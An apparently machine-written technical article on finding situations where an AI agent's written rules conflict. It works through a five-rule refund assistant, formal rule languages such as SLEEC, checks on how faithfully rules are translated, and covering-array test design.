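# Generating test situations that expose conflicts between an agent's rules

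## What it means for an agent's rules to conflict

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on text that processes a request and determines what to write or which software tool to use next. The people who deploy an agent usually give it written rules, which state what it must or must not do in given circumstances. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from issuing a refund over $200 without a manager's approval. Rules conflict when every action available to the agent in some situation would break at least one of them. This can happen even if each rule is sensible on its own and the agent is perfectly obedient. Testers therefore try to construct such situations before the agent encounters one in use.

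An agent's rules can easily conflict because they come from different sources. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, point out that an agent may take instructions from its operator, a configuration file, the user, the output of a tool and its own saved notes, and that these often disagree. Workplace handbooks can also contradict themselves. Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, describe policies that different people revise at different times, so that a contradiction goes unnoticed until an employee follows one clause and thereby violates another. They ran an automatic detector over published policies and confirmed five contradictions by hand, three in a university's regulations and two in the US Department of Defense's civilian personnel policies. An agent that receives such a handbook as its instructions also receives its contradictions.

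A *situation* is the facts and history the agent faces when it must act, such as who is asking, what they bought and what the agent has already promised them. A *scenario* is a situation turned into something a tester can run on the agent, such as a conversation, a tool environment or a simulation. For example, "A member wants $350 back on day 20 and no manager is reachable" is a situation. It becomes a scenario once someone has written the member's messages and filled a mock order database to match.

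With R for the set of rules and A(s) for the actions available in situation s, the definition of a conflict is short:

A situation is a rule conflict if and only if every action the agent could take there breaks at least one of its rules.

A concrete situation s of this kind is a *witness*, since it shows by example that the conflict exists. Whether there is a conflict depends on the available actions A(s) as well as the rules. For example, many apparent conflicts disappear if the agent can hand the customer to a human colleague and no rule forbids it.

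### A refund assistant with five rules

Consider an online shop that lets an agent handle refund requests. The shop flags accounts that it suspects of fraud, and it gives the assistant five rules:

- **R1.** A member who asks within 60 days of delivery gets the refund in the same conversation.
- **R2.** The assistant issues a refund over $200 only after a manager approves it.
- **R3.** A flagged account gets no refund.
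- **R4.** The assistant tells a refused customer the true reason.
- **R5.** The assistant tells no customer that the account is flagged.

Each rule plausibly has a good motive. R1 keeps members loyal, R2 limits losses, R4 keeps the assistant honest, and R5 keeps fraudsters from learning what gave them away. If an account is flagged, the flag is the true reason for a refusal, even if something else would also prevent the refund. If no rule requires or forbids a refund, the assistant may grant or refuse one.

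Six circumstances can vary from one request to the next. Testers call such a circumstance a *factor*, and here each factor has two values.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Amount | up to $200, over $200 |
| Days since delivery | up to 60, over 60 |
| Customer is a member | yes, no |
| Account is flagged | yes, no |
| Manager's approval obtainable now | yes, no |
| Item is damaged | yes, no |

Six two-valued factors give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The shop's software suspends a customer's membership when it flags the account, so the 16 combinations in which a customer is both a member and flagged cannot occur, which leaves 48. A fact about the environment that rules out situations in this way is a *world constraint*. The damage factor doesn't appear in any of the five rules. It represents the many details of a real case that are irrelevant to the rules, each of which doubles the number of situations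 without adding a new kind of conflict.

### Why testing one rule at a time falls short

A competent assistant can pass a separate test for each of the five rules, and the shop will have learned nothing about conflicts between them. For R1, a tester plays a member who returns a $40 lamp on day ten, and checks that the assistant issues the refund. For R2, the order costs $350, a manager is available, and the tester checks whether the assistant asks the manager first. For R3, a flagged customer requests a refund, and the tester checks that the assistant doesn't issue one. For R4, the assistant turns down a non-member on day 90 and has to explain why. For R5, a flagged customer asks whether anything is wrong with the account.

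The situations in the tests for R1 and R2 were too easy to expose anything, because the lamp was cheap and the manager was there. The test for R3 did put the assistant in a situation with no compliant action, but the tester only checked whether money moved. If the tester had also scored that conversation against R4 and R5, they would have found a violation no matter what the assistant wrote. So a tester needs situations where several rules apply to the same decision, and has to score each run against all of the rules.

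Telephone engineers encountered such conflicts decades ago and called them *feature interactions*. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines a feature as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. Call forwarding is one. Computer-controlled telephone switches made features possible in the 1960s, and companies kept adding them. *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) notes that developers usually build and test each feature in isolation. It gives the example of a subscriber who has both call waiting and forwarding-when-busy, and who is on the phone when another call arrives. The system can't both hold the call, as call waiting requires, and forward it. Other conflicts involve several people. For example, A's phone blocks outgoing calls to C, but A rings B, whose phone forwards calls to C. Either the block or the forwarding has to fail,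 although both are ordinary settings.

By the late 1980s the problem had become a crisis for the industry, according to Dagstuhl's *Feature Interactions* (2014), the summary of a research seminar on the subject. In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996) examined eight common telephone features at the research company Bellcore. Twenty of the 28 possible pairs had documented interactions, 37 in all. These figures show how often separately designed features affect each other, but only some of the interactions are harmful conflicts. The term "interaction" covers any way in which one feature changes the effect of another, and Zave insists that some interactions are useful and deliberate.

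Researchers later applied the idea to other machines, including cars. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues studied self-driving systems in which cruise control and emergency braking both command the same brake. Cruise control may command the car to keep pace with the vehicle ahead while emergency braking commands it to stop.

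### Three clashes in the refund example

R1 and R2 conflict if, for example, a member asks on day 20 for a $350 refund and no manager can be reached. The assistant breaks R2 if it pays and R1 if it waits, because R1 requires the refund in the same conversation. The conflict requires four conditions: the customer is a member, the request falls within 60 days, the amount is over $200, and approval is unobtainable. If any one of these doesn't hold, the assistant can comply with both rules. Membership implies that the account is unflagged, so only the damage factor can vary, and the conflict occurs in 2 of the 48 possible situations. A tester who picks possible situations at random would hit it about once in 24 tries.

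R3, R4 and R5 together conflict whenever a flagged customer asks for a refund, because each of the three things the assistant can do breaks a rule.

| Action | Rule broken |
|---|---|
| Pay the refund | R3 |
| Refuse and name the flag | R5 |
| Refuse and give another reason, or none | R4 |

This happens in all 16 possible situations with a flagged account. But no two of these rules conflict. Without R3, the flag no longer bars a refund, so the assistant can pay or, if the amount is over $200 and no manager is available, refuse and truthfully cite the missing approval. Without R4, it can refuse without giving the reason, and without R5, it can refuse and explain. The three form a *minimal conflicting set*, which is a set of rules that conflict in a situation but stop conflicting if any one of them is dropped. Someone who checks the rulebook two rules at a time will find no conflict. Testing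 agents on pairs is similarly limited, as Laddha and colleagues observe that results on pairs of conflicting instructions cannot determine what a model does when three or more conflict.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains a conflict much like the one in the flagged account. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) split the August 2026 release into 405 rules, used a language model to look for inconsistencies, and confirmed five after manual review. In one of the five, the assistant must operate within applicable law and must also tell the user about any content it leaves out for legal reasons. If a local law required an omission and forbade any mention of it, the assistant could not obey the law and also tell the user about the omission.

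That conflict has the same ingredients as the refund case: something withheld, a duty to say why, and a ban on saying why. It involves two rules instead of three only because "follow the law" requires both the withholding and the silence. The number of rules in a conflict depends partly on how finely someone has divided the text. This matters because Xie and colleagues' formal definition covers only pairs. Under it, two rules of equal authority conflict if there is a feasible situation in which the preconditions of both hold and no behaviour satisfies what both require. R3, R4 and R5, written as separate rules, would not meet this definition.

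R1 and R3 cannot currently conflict in this shop, although on paper they look like the plainest contradiction of all. R1 requires a refund for a member inside the 60-day window, and R3 forbids one for a flagged account. Both rules apply in eight of the 64 raw combinations, but all eight involve a flagged member, which the shop's software never allows. Sami and colleagues' definition of a contradiction likewise requires that some situation fall within the scope of both clauses. For example, a leave policy for faculty does not conflict with a stricter one for temporary staff, because the two never apply to the same employee. If the shop later lets flagged customers keep their membership, R1 and R3 will conflict even though no rule has changed.

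In 18 of the 48 possible situations, the assistant has no action that complies with all its rules. Two conflicts account for these situations. R1 and R2 conflict only when four circumstances coincide, while R3, R4 and R5 conflict whenever the account is flagged. The number of rules in a conflict is separate from the number of circumstances that trigger it, and a method that copes with one may fail on the other. Comparing rules in pairs can reveal the conflict between R1 and R2 but never the three-rule conflict. A batch of tests that includes every pair of factor values is sure to contain a flagged account but may well miss the combination of four circumstances that makes R1 and R2 conflict.

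In practice, a conflict sometimes involves only a few rules and depends on only a few conditions. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, analysed rules for nine systems, including a robot that helps people dress and a drone that detects tree disease. They found 20 conflicts that arise in particular situations. Each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of 20 to 33 environmental conditions, though a person reading the rules would still have to guess which conditions those were.

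### Which clashes count

Some rules can never be followed when they apply, because other rules make compliance impossible. Feng and colleagues give the example of the dressing robot. One rule requires it to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, provided the user is not underdressed. Another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request, so no timing satisfies both. R3 conflicts with R4 and R5 in the same way, but that contradiction is harder to spot because it arises only from all three rules together.

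Other rules are almost always compatible and conflict only in particular circumstances, as R1 and R2 do. Xie and colleagues take an example from the Model Spec. When editing text, the model should change only what the user asked it to change, and when it produces code for use, the code should run. These requirements conflict when a user pastes in a program with a syntax error, asks only for explanatory comments, and wants nothing back except code. Fixing the error changes something the user did not ask to change, but leaving it returns a program that does not run. There would be no conflict if the program were correct or the response could include a remark about the error.

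A stated priority can remove a conflict between rules. Suppose the shop adds that R2 prevails over R1. The assistant then breaks no rule by making the member with the $350 order wait for a manager, because R1 now in effect has an exception. Zave describes the same method in telephone systems, where several features may respond to a busy line, such as call forwarding and voice mail. The system applies only the enabled feature with the highest priority. By design, a lower-ranking feature does not act, even if its own description, read alone, says it should. The Model Spec similarly ranks its sections by authority, from "root" down to "guideline", and a higher section prevails over a lower one. Xie and colleagues therefore looked for conflicts only among rules of the same rank.

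Engineers cannot always give rules a fixed ranking. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues describe a car that reaches a junction as the light turns from orange to red. Cruise control commands acceleration because the car in front has accelerated, while the traffic-sign feature commands braking. Braking should take priority if the car can stop safely, and otherwise cruise control should. Whether the car can stop safely depends on its speed and position, the road, the weather and the distance to the car behind. The priority is therefore a conditional rule, which engineers also have to test.

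It is harder to tell whether vague principles conflict. "Be considerate" and "be candid" can favour different answers, yet an answer may follow each to some degree, and people will disagree about whether it has broken either. One of the five inconsistencies that Xie and colleagues validated is close to this kind of case. A user describes conduct that put their child at risk and asks for reassurance that they are not a bad mother. One passage of the Model Spec permits polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery. This case may not meet the strict definition of a conflict, because an assistant that withholds the permitted reassurance breaks no rule. Language models usually generate the scenarios for such trade-offs, and these scenarios need a different kind of scoring.

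### Vacuous and situational conflict

Feng and colleagues precisely define rules that can never be followed once they apply and rules that fail only in some situations. Their rules have the form "when event *e* occurs and condition *p* holds, then do (or avoid) something within a time limit". An event is something that happens at an instant, such as a request to open the curtains. A condition concerns *measures*, which are values the system can read, such as whether the user is underdressed. A *trace* σ records what happened as a finite sequence of states, each with its events, the values of all measures and a time. L(Rules) is the set of all traces that fulfil every rule.

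A rule r is *vacuously conflicting* if no trace in L(Rules) ever triggers it. With Trig(r) for the set of traces in which *e* occurs at least once while *p* holds:

> r is vacuously conflicting in Rules ⇔ L(Rules) ∩ Trig(r) = ∅.

The agent can obey the whole rulebook only if the circumstances of r never arise. It can rarely prevent them, since customers and patients decide what they ask for.

Situational conflict needs a notion of history. Let h be a trace up to and including the moment at which r is triggered, and let m hold whatever is already settled about the values of measures afterwards, which may be nothing. Write h ⊢ Rules if no rule has yet been broken in h. Then:

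A rule r is situationally conflicting in Rules if and only if there is a pair (h, m) such that h triggers r in its last state, h ⊢ Rules, and no trace σ in L(Rules) both extends h and agrees with m.

An agent's rules conflict when the agent has broken none of them so far, one of the rules now applies, and every possible continuation leads to a violation. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an editor for rules of this kind, gives the example of an assistive robot whose rules about calling the emergency services conflict when the smoke alarm goes off while a person is lying on the floor and has not agreed to a call.

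Whether two rules conflict can depend on the history h, as another pair of curtain rules from Feng and colleagues shows. Once the robot has called for support, it must open the curtains within 40 minutes. If the user asks for open curtains while not underdressed, it must keep them closed for 30 minutes. Suppose the call for support comes at minute 1 and the request at minute 11, with the curtains still closed. The robot must open them by minute 41 but must also keep them closed until minute 41, so it cannot follow both rules. Had the request come at minute 5, the robot could have opened the curtains between minutes 35 and 41. The two versions differ only in the time between the call and the request. Both contain the same events, and the robot has broken no rules in either version by the time of the request.

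A rule is vacuously conflicting exactly when it conflicts in every situation that triggers it. Among the refund rules, R3 applies in 16 possible situations and fails in all 16, so it is vacuously conflicting. R1 applies in eight and fails in two, so its conflict is only situational. These counts already take into account the world constraint, which must be added separately because the definitions don't include it. The condition h ⊢ Rules ensures that nobody has broken a rule so far, but not that the history could happen. Without the added fact that flagging suspends membership, the impossible clash between R1 and R3 would qualify as a situational conflict.

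Careful reading seems to catch vacuous conflicts better than situational ones. In the nine projects that Feng and colleagues studied, lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others wrote 233 rules, then met to review and agree on them. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, later found no vacuous conflicts and 20 situational ones, spread over six of the projects. Feng and colleagues credit the review for the absence of vacuous conflicts. That is plausible, but nobody counted the conflicts before the review, so vacuous ones may have been rare to begin with. The 20 situational conflicts are a minimum, because the method detects only some forms of them.

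## Turning written rules into a form a program can search

A solver cannot look for conflicts in English sentences. For example, people had to write each of the dressing robot's rules in a small formal language before a solver could check them. If a formal rule differs in meaning from the original sentence, the solver may report conflicts that do not exist or miss real ones.

### Splitting the text and naming its parts

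The translator, who may be a person or a language model, first splits the text into single rules. A shop's policy might say "Members get refunds for 60 days, but a manager must approve anything over $200." That sentence contains two rules with different conditions, and the shop may later change one without the other. It helps to keep the original wording beside each rule. The Formal Context Protocol (*FCP*, Shashank, 2026) checks AI-written programs, replies and agents against the request behind them. It attaches to each requirement the exact words it came from and a note of any ambiguity. A program then checks that the quoted words occur in the source, so a language model cannot invent a quotation.

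The translator then names the events, facts and actions that the rules mention. In the refund example, the customer's request and the assistant's payment are events. Membership, the amount and the days since delivery are facts that the assistant can look up.

Some rules mention nothing that an agent can look up. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) replaces such rules with proxies. For a care robot, "respect the user's autonomy" becomes "obtain the user's assent", which the robot can check through speech recognition. The proxy makes the rule testable but narrower, since a user can assent without understanding the question.

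A solver treats all these names as arbitrary labels. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that must mute its notifications when the battery is low and also send the user a warning. A solver finds no conflict between these two rules unless its input states that muting prevents the warning. The refund example would have the same problem if R1 required an action called "IssueRefund" and R3 required one called "RefuseRefund", since a solver could satisfy both rules by doing both. Having R3 forbid "IssueRefund" instead avoids this. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest missing relations of this kind, used a program to filter out the inconsistent ones, and asked people to review the rest.

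### The SLEEC notation

SLEEC is a rule language named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it expresses. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues developed it with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists (*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, 2025). Feng and colleagues wrote their curtain rules in SLEEC.

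In SLEEC, "when" introduces the event and any condition on measures, and "then" introduces the response. A measure can be true or false, a number, or a position on a scale such as light, moderate and strong. "Not" before the response forbids it, and "within" sets the time limit. A prohibition needs a time limit because otherwise a single trigger would forbid the response forever.

"Otherwise" introduces a fallback for a missed deadline. For example, a firefighting drone that starts its camera near a person must sound an alarm within two seconds, and otherwise fly home. The drone would fly home if its loudspeaker were broken, but also if another rule forbade the alarm, so a fallback can remove a conflict between rules. If R1 ended with "otherwise pass the customer to a colleague", the assistant could follow both R1 and R2 when no manager is reachable.

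"Unless" introduces an exception, and exceptions can have exceptions of their own:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
    unless personNearby then GoHome
    unless temperature > 35
```

The last exception that holds determines the response. If someone is nearby, the drone flies home instead of sounding a loud alarm beside them. If the air is also hotter than 35 °C, there is probably a fire, and the rule requires nothing.

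In ordinary English, "unless" is ambiguous. "Members get a refund unless the account is flagged" could mean that the shop need not pay a flagged member or that it must not. Only the second reading adds a prohibition, which might conflict with another rule. In SLEEC, an exception with no response of its own only switches the rule off, so an author who wants the prohibition has to write it out. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) recommends avoiding "unless" and writing a chain of conditions. The curtain robot's rule then becomes "if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else if the user is not highly distressed, keep them closed; else open them." But the people who helped design SLEEC strongly preferred "unless" to if-then-else, because they found rules with several exceptions easier to read that way.

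People can write rules in the wording they prefer, and a program can then turn the exceptions into conditions. Feng and colleagues convert "open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed" into a rule that applies only when the user is not underdressed. The solver works on the converted rule.

### Translating R1 and R2

R1 requires a refund "in the same conversation", but SLEEC measures deadlines in units of time. Suppose the shop's software closes every conversation after 30 minutes. R1 then becomes:

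```
R1  when RefundRequest and member and daysSinceDelivery <= 60
    then IssueRefund within 30 minutes
```

The formal rule is close to the written one but not identical. If the customer leaves after five minutes and the assistant pays at minute 20, the assistant satisfies the formal rule but breaks the written one.

R2 is harder. It permits a refund over $200 "only after a manager approves it", and a translator might first write:

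```
R2  when RefundRequest and amount > 200 and not managerApproved
    then not IssueRefund within 30 minutes
```

SLEEC evaluates the condition when the request arrives, before any manager has approved the refund. The rule therefore blocks the refund for 30 minutes even if a manager approves it after two. A solver would report a conflict with R1 whenever a member asks in time for a refund of more than $200, which happens in 4 of the 48 possible situations, but the conflict is real in only two of them.

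Replacing "managerApproved" with "approvalObtainable", the factor from the table, gives the right two situations. But the new rule is too weak for scoring an assistant's behaviour, because it allows the assistant to pay $350 without asking anyone as long as a manager is available. So a translation that works for finding conflicts may be wrong for judging the agent.

The conflict also depends on the prohibition's time limit. If the translator had chosen 20 minutes for R2, the assistant could pay at minute 25 and follow both formal rules. Neither 20 nor 30 minutes appears in the shop's text.

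Many searches can ignore time and treat each situation as a single decision. Let *pay* mean that the assistant issues the refund in this conversation. Then:

> R1: member ∧ days ≤ 60 ⇒ pay
>
> R2: pay ∧ amount > 200 ⇒ approvalObtainable

For a member who wants $350 back on day 20 with no manager available, R1 makes *pay* true and R2 makes it false.

R4 and R5 concern what the assistant writes, so someone has to label its sentences, for example as "names the flag" or "gives a reason". Shashank had two language models label replies to a prompt this way. They disagreed on only one of 189 decisions, but they agreed on two labels that differed from the reference labelling, and one of these changed the verdict on a rule.

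### Choosing factors and values

Most of the factors come from the conditions in the rules. R1 supplies membership and days since delivery, R2 supplies the amount and the manager's approval, and R3 supplies the flag. Testers can add others that might influence the assistant, such as damage to the item. A factor can also describe the history, such as whether the assistant has already promised a refund. The world constraints also need a formal version. The only one here is flagged ⇒ not member.

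Each factor then needs concrete values. When a rule contains a threshold, the most useful values are next to it. Testing $200.00 and $200.01 shows whether an assistant wrongly asks for approval at exactly $200, while testing $40 and $350 does not. "Within 60 days" is less clear, because a reader could count the day of delivery as day zero or day one. Testing days 59, 60 and 61 covers both interpretations.

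Shashank's program similarly takes every whole number in the request, the numbers just below and above it, and the ends of each permitted range, then adds random values. Some conflicts exist only at such a boundary, for example when one rule makes shipping free for orders of $50 or more and another requires that adding items never lower the total charge. Test inputs chosen largely around boundaries exposed 71 of the 72 bugs that Shashank had planted in nine small programming tasks.

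A threshold may also apply to a computed quantity. If a customer returns three items, R2 presumably applies to their total, so the tester needs prices that add up to exactly $200. Shashank uses a solver to find such inputs by working backwards from the boundary.

Each extra value adds more tests. In the refund example, using three amounts and three days instead of two of each raises the number of possible situations from 48 to 108. Two values per factor are enough when the threshold is clearly worded.

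### MANTRA: checking two translations against each other

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates the translation for agents that act through software tools. It does this to generate test tasks that a program can score, not to find conflicts. Its system starts from a procedural manual and a list of tools. It selects a few related passages, and the language model GPT-5.4 invents tasks based on them, each with a request and a set of starting facts.

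The model then translates the passages twice. For each task, it writes *checks*, which specify the tool calls that must or must not occur and their order. Separately, it writes a *world model*, which lists the facts that can change and states, for each tool, what must be true before a call and what the call changes. R2 could appear in both. The check would require a manager's approval before any call to pay more than $200. The world model would require that, before a call to the payment tool, the amount is at most $200 or the manager has approved.

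The notation for checks has separate forms for "if this call occurs, it must come after that one" and "both calls must occur, in this order". R2 needs the first form, because the second would penalise an assistant for properly refusing a refund.

A solver then searches for sequences of up to 16 tool calls on which the two translations disagree. It first looks for sequences that pass all the checks but violate a precondition in the world model. For example, one manual required an employee to check the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker to fetch an item. The checks required both calls but not their order. The solver returned a two-call sequence with the assignment first, and the language model added the missing check. The solver then looks for sequences that the world model allows but that fail exactly one check, which suggests that the check is too strict.

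After each disagreement, the language model decides which translation is wrong and proposes a correction, and the solver runs again. This continues for at most five rounds. If the two translations still disagree, the system refers the task to a human reviewer.

Anand and colleagues' final set has 285 tasks in six domains, including airline bookings, retail and cabin safety. They say the method scales to manuals of more than 50 pages, but only the cabin-safety manual, at 16,644 words, is close to that length. The other five have between 566 and 3,715 words. The language model generated 703 tasks, of which 297 passed automatic validation. Anand and colleagues discarded the other 406 (58%), which would have needed human review. They observed that unresolved disagreements arose mainly where the manual was ambiguous. Discarding these tasks is reasonable when building a benchmark, but someone looking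 for rule conflicts would want to examine the ambiguous passages first.

Anand and colleagues then inspected the validated tasks by hand, corrected some and removed 12. The remaining errors were ones that the solver could not detect, because both translations were logically consistent:

- Some checks demanded an exact string, so a delivery address ending in "United Kingdom" would fail if the check said "UK".
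- Some airline checks used city names where the booking tool expected airport codes.
- One check accepted only cookies as food for a diabetic patient, because the list of other suitable foods was in a passage that the system had not selected.
- Some checks allowed only one call to a laboratory test, although the manual set no such limit.

One rule, the cabin-safety manual's instruction not to inform passengers of bomb threats, had no workable translation because a check can forbid only all announcements or one exact sentence. R5, which forbids the assistant from telling customers about the flag, would cause the same difficulty.

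Anand and colleagues found no task in which the language model made the same mistake in both translations. This is encouraging, but the same model wrote both, and Shashank's experiments show that shared mistakes do occur.

### Why translation is the weakest link

Shashank distinguishes conformance from fidelity. *Conformance* means that a program, reply or agent satisfies a formal version of a requirement, and software can often settle this with a proof. *Fidelity* means that the formal version preserves the meaning of the original words. Although no procedure can prove fidelity, a single example can disprove it. If two independent translators produce versions that give different results for a concrete case, at least one version is wrong, and the person who wrote the requirement can say which.

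Shashank tested this on specifications for four pieces of computer hardware. Two language models, which could not see each other's work, translated the requirements of each into formal properties. All 98 translations were well formed, but only 44 matched the intended meaning. The others differed in timing, in their conditions or in how they resolved contradictions. When Shashank accepted these translations as written and used them to check faulty designs, the checks passed 56 of the 244 requirements that the designs violated.

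The "intended meaning" was also a formal version, written with the help of a model from the same family as the translators, so its fidelity is a matter of judgement too. But other work has found similar problems. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) evaluates translations of mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For one system, 87.2% of the translations compiled, but only 57.7% passed a check of their meaning. *Know Your Limits* (2026) identifies translation as the main bottleneck in legal reasoning with solvers. Language models left out parts of the text or added assumptions it did not support, even when prompted to state their assumptions.

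Shashank's two hardware translators disagreed on 45 requirements, and every disagreement signaled a real error. They agreed on only 11, and both were wrong on two of those. They had taken an ambiguous sentence too literally in the specification for a device that should give several users fair turns.

So many disagreements would mean a lot of questions for whoever wrote the rules, but some disagreements don't matter because they concern cases that other requirements exclude. For example, two versions of R1 might differ on whether a flagged member gets a refund, but the shop's software allows no flagged members. When Shashank required the two versions to match exactly, the system could accept 7 of 104 translations without human review. Ignoring differences that the other requirements rule out raised this to 31, and none of those 31 let a faulty design pass.

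### A misreading that hid a conflict

One of Shashank's programming tasks involved a gift card with a maximum balance of $500. Loading $100 or more earns a $5 bonus, and the program must reject "a load that would take it over" the limit. If someone loads $495.01 onto an empty card, the rules taken literally require the program to accept the load, because $495.01 is below the limit. But the bonus then brings the balance to $500.01, so the rules conflict.

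Two independent translators counted the bonus as part of the load, and so did all three language models that wrote the program. On this reading, the program rejects the load and there is no conflict. Many shop owners would probably be happy with that, but Shashank had fixed a different meaning in advance. The shop would also never have learned that it had a choice to make. The system approved all three programs, although each violated the literal rule.

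This kind of error is especially harmful in a search for conflicts. A translator with common sense tends to choose a reading that makes the rules consistent, which removes the conflict before a solver can find it. In the refund example, a translator might take "gets the refund in the same conversation" to mean "gets it once any necessary approval arrives". R1 and R2 would then never conflict in the translation, but an assistant that follows R1 literally would still face the conflict.

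Translating the formula back into English may not reveal such a mistake. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) turned Texas traffic and wildlife statutes into formulas, translated each formula into English and back into a formula, and tested whether the two formulas were equivalent. Rules that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed, so the method finds unstable translations. But a formula that counts the gift-card bonus could be translated into English that also counts it, and still pass the test.

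To address this, Shashank added another translator, told to use whichever interpretation the others had not chosen. A language model had already marked the gift-card phrase as ambiguous when it split up the request. Any requirement whose meaning changed under the new translation went back to the author as a question. Across the ten programming tasks, this step removed all three false approvals but also withheld 12 of 87 correct ones. Shashank designed it after seeing the gift-card failure, so its success there is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

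The remedy also depends on someone noticing the ambiguity. The language models that split up the hardware specifications caught every planted defect, but they marked between 73% and 95% of the requirements as ambiguous, so a person still has much to review. Writing a separate formal version for each plausible reading and searching them all is practical for a small rulebook like the shop's. If R1 and R2 conflict under only one reading, the shop can remove the conflict by saying which reading it meant.

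## Covering combinations of circumstances with few tests

Once a tester has listed the factors, their values and the world constraints, the simplest way to look for conflicts is to try every possible situation. The refund assistant has only 48 situations, but 30 two-valued factors give over a billion combinations. A *covering array* is a much shorter table of tests that still includes every combination of values of any two factors, or any three, or however many the tester chooses.

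The method needs no formal version of the rules, so errors in translating them can't affect the situations it produces. But the table only lists situations, and someone still has to check each row to see whether any action complies with all the rules.

### What a covering array guarantees

Suppose there are k factors. Let P be the set of possible situations, meaning the combinations of one value per factor that satisfy all the world constraints. A covering array of *strength* t is a table in which every row belongs to P and the following holds:

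> For any t of the k factors, if a combination of their values occurs anywhere in P, it also occurs in at least one row.

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) defines covering arrays without constraints. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that every row be possible and removes the requirement to cover impossible combinations. Its example is a computer system with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. One constraint excludes two of the 36 combinations. Nine tests are enough to include every possible pair of values.

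If a conflict occurs whenever t particular values coincide, every array of strength t contains a test in which it occurs. This is true regardless of how the agent behaves or how common the situation is, but only for the factors in the table. If a conflict depends on whether the assistant has already promised a refund, and no factor records that, an array of any strength could miss it.

### A pairwise table for the refund assistant

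Testers call a table of strength 2 *pairwise*. The refund example has 15 pairs of factors, and each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 60 combinations. One of these, a flagged member, is impossible, so the table must include the other 59. A single test includes 15 of them, one for each pair of factors.

The first test can be any situation that could occur. The second should differ from it as much as possible, so that it repeats no pair of circumstances. Later tests inevitably repeat some pairs.

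| Test | Amount | Days | Member | Flagged | Approval obtainable | Damaged | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to $200 | over 60 | yes | no | no | no | 15 |
| 2 | over $200 | up to 60 | no | yes | no | yes | 15 |
| 3 | over $200 | up to 60 | yes | no | yes | yes | 11 |
| 4 | over $200 | over 60 | no | yes | yes | no | 10 |
| 5 | up to $200 | up to 60 | no | yes | yes | no | 5 |
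| 6 | up to $200 | over 60 | no | no | no | yes | 3 |

The six numbers in the last column add up to 59, so the table is complete. Tests 2, 4 and 5 involve flagged accounts, and each exposes the conflict between R3, R4 and R5.

None of the tests in the table produces the clash between R1 and R2, which needs a member who asks within 60 days for more than $200 when approval can't be obtained. Test 3 has the first three of these circumstances, but a manager is available. Test 2 has the last three, but the customer isn't a member. Each pair of the four values appears in some test, but no test has all four.

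Another pairwise table might include the clash by luck. For example, swapping "yes" and "no" throughout the approval column keeps every pair covered and makes test 3 include the clash. The tester has no reason to prefer either table, since both meet the definition.

Strength 3 doesn't guarantee a test of the conflict between R1 and R2 either. If the two situations in which they conflict are removed from the 48 possible ones, the remaining 46 still include every combination of any three values, because any three values leave at least one of the four critical circumstances free to vary. Strength 4 does guarantee it, because the four values that produce the conflict form one of the combinations that the table has to include.

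### The smallest tables for six factors

Lawrence and colleagues list the fewest tests possible for two-valued factors without constraints. For six factors, the figures are:

| Strength | Fewest tests | Certain to include the R1–R2 clash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | no |
| 3 | 12 | no |
| 4 | 21 | yes |
| 6 (all combinations) | 64 | yes |

The ban on flagged members happens to leave the first three figures unchanged. At strength 4, this is because membership must appear with every combination of values for any three of the four factors amount, days, approval and damage, which takes at least eight tests with members. Flagged accounts likewise need eight more. For customers who are neither members nor flagged, those two facts take up two of the four places in a combination, so only pairs of the other factors have to appear, which takes five tests. The total is 8 + 8 + 5 = 21.

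A tester can reach this total by splitting the 16 combinations of amount, days, approval and damage between members and flagged accounts. Members get the eight in which an even number of factors take their second value, and flagged accounts get the other eight. Exactly one of the 21 tests then puts R1 and R2 in conflict.

With so few factors, the saving is modest. If the tester picked 21 different situations at random from the 48, they would include the clash about 69% of the time. The advantage of covering arrays grows with the number of factors, because the smallest table of a given strength grows much more slowly than the number of combinations.

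When a test exposes a conflict, the tester can find the cause by changing one factor at a time. For R1 and R2, changing any of the four critical circumstances removes the conflict, but replacing a damaged item with an intact one doesn't.

### How programs build the tables

For two-valued factors without constraints, the smallest pairwise table has N tests, where N is the smallest number for which the binomial coefficient C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) is at least the number of factors. Five tests can cover only C(4, 3) = 4 factors, too few for the refund example, while six can cover up to C(5, 3) = 10. Six tests cover ten factors if every factor is "yes" in one test and each factor is also "yes" in a different two of the other five.

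Outside this case, mathematicians rarely know the smallest size. In 2011, Lawrence and colleagues could give exact values for strengths between 3 and k − 3 in only thirteen cases. Most programs therefore look for a small enough table rather than the smallest one.

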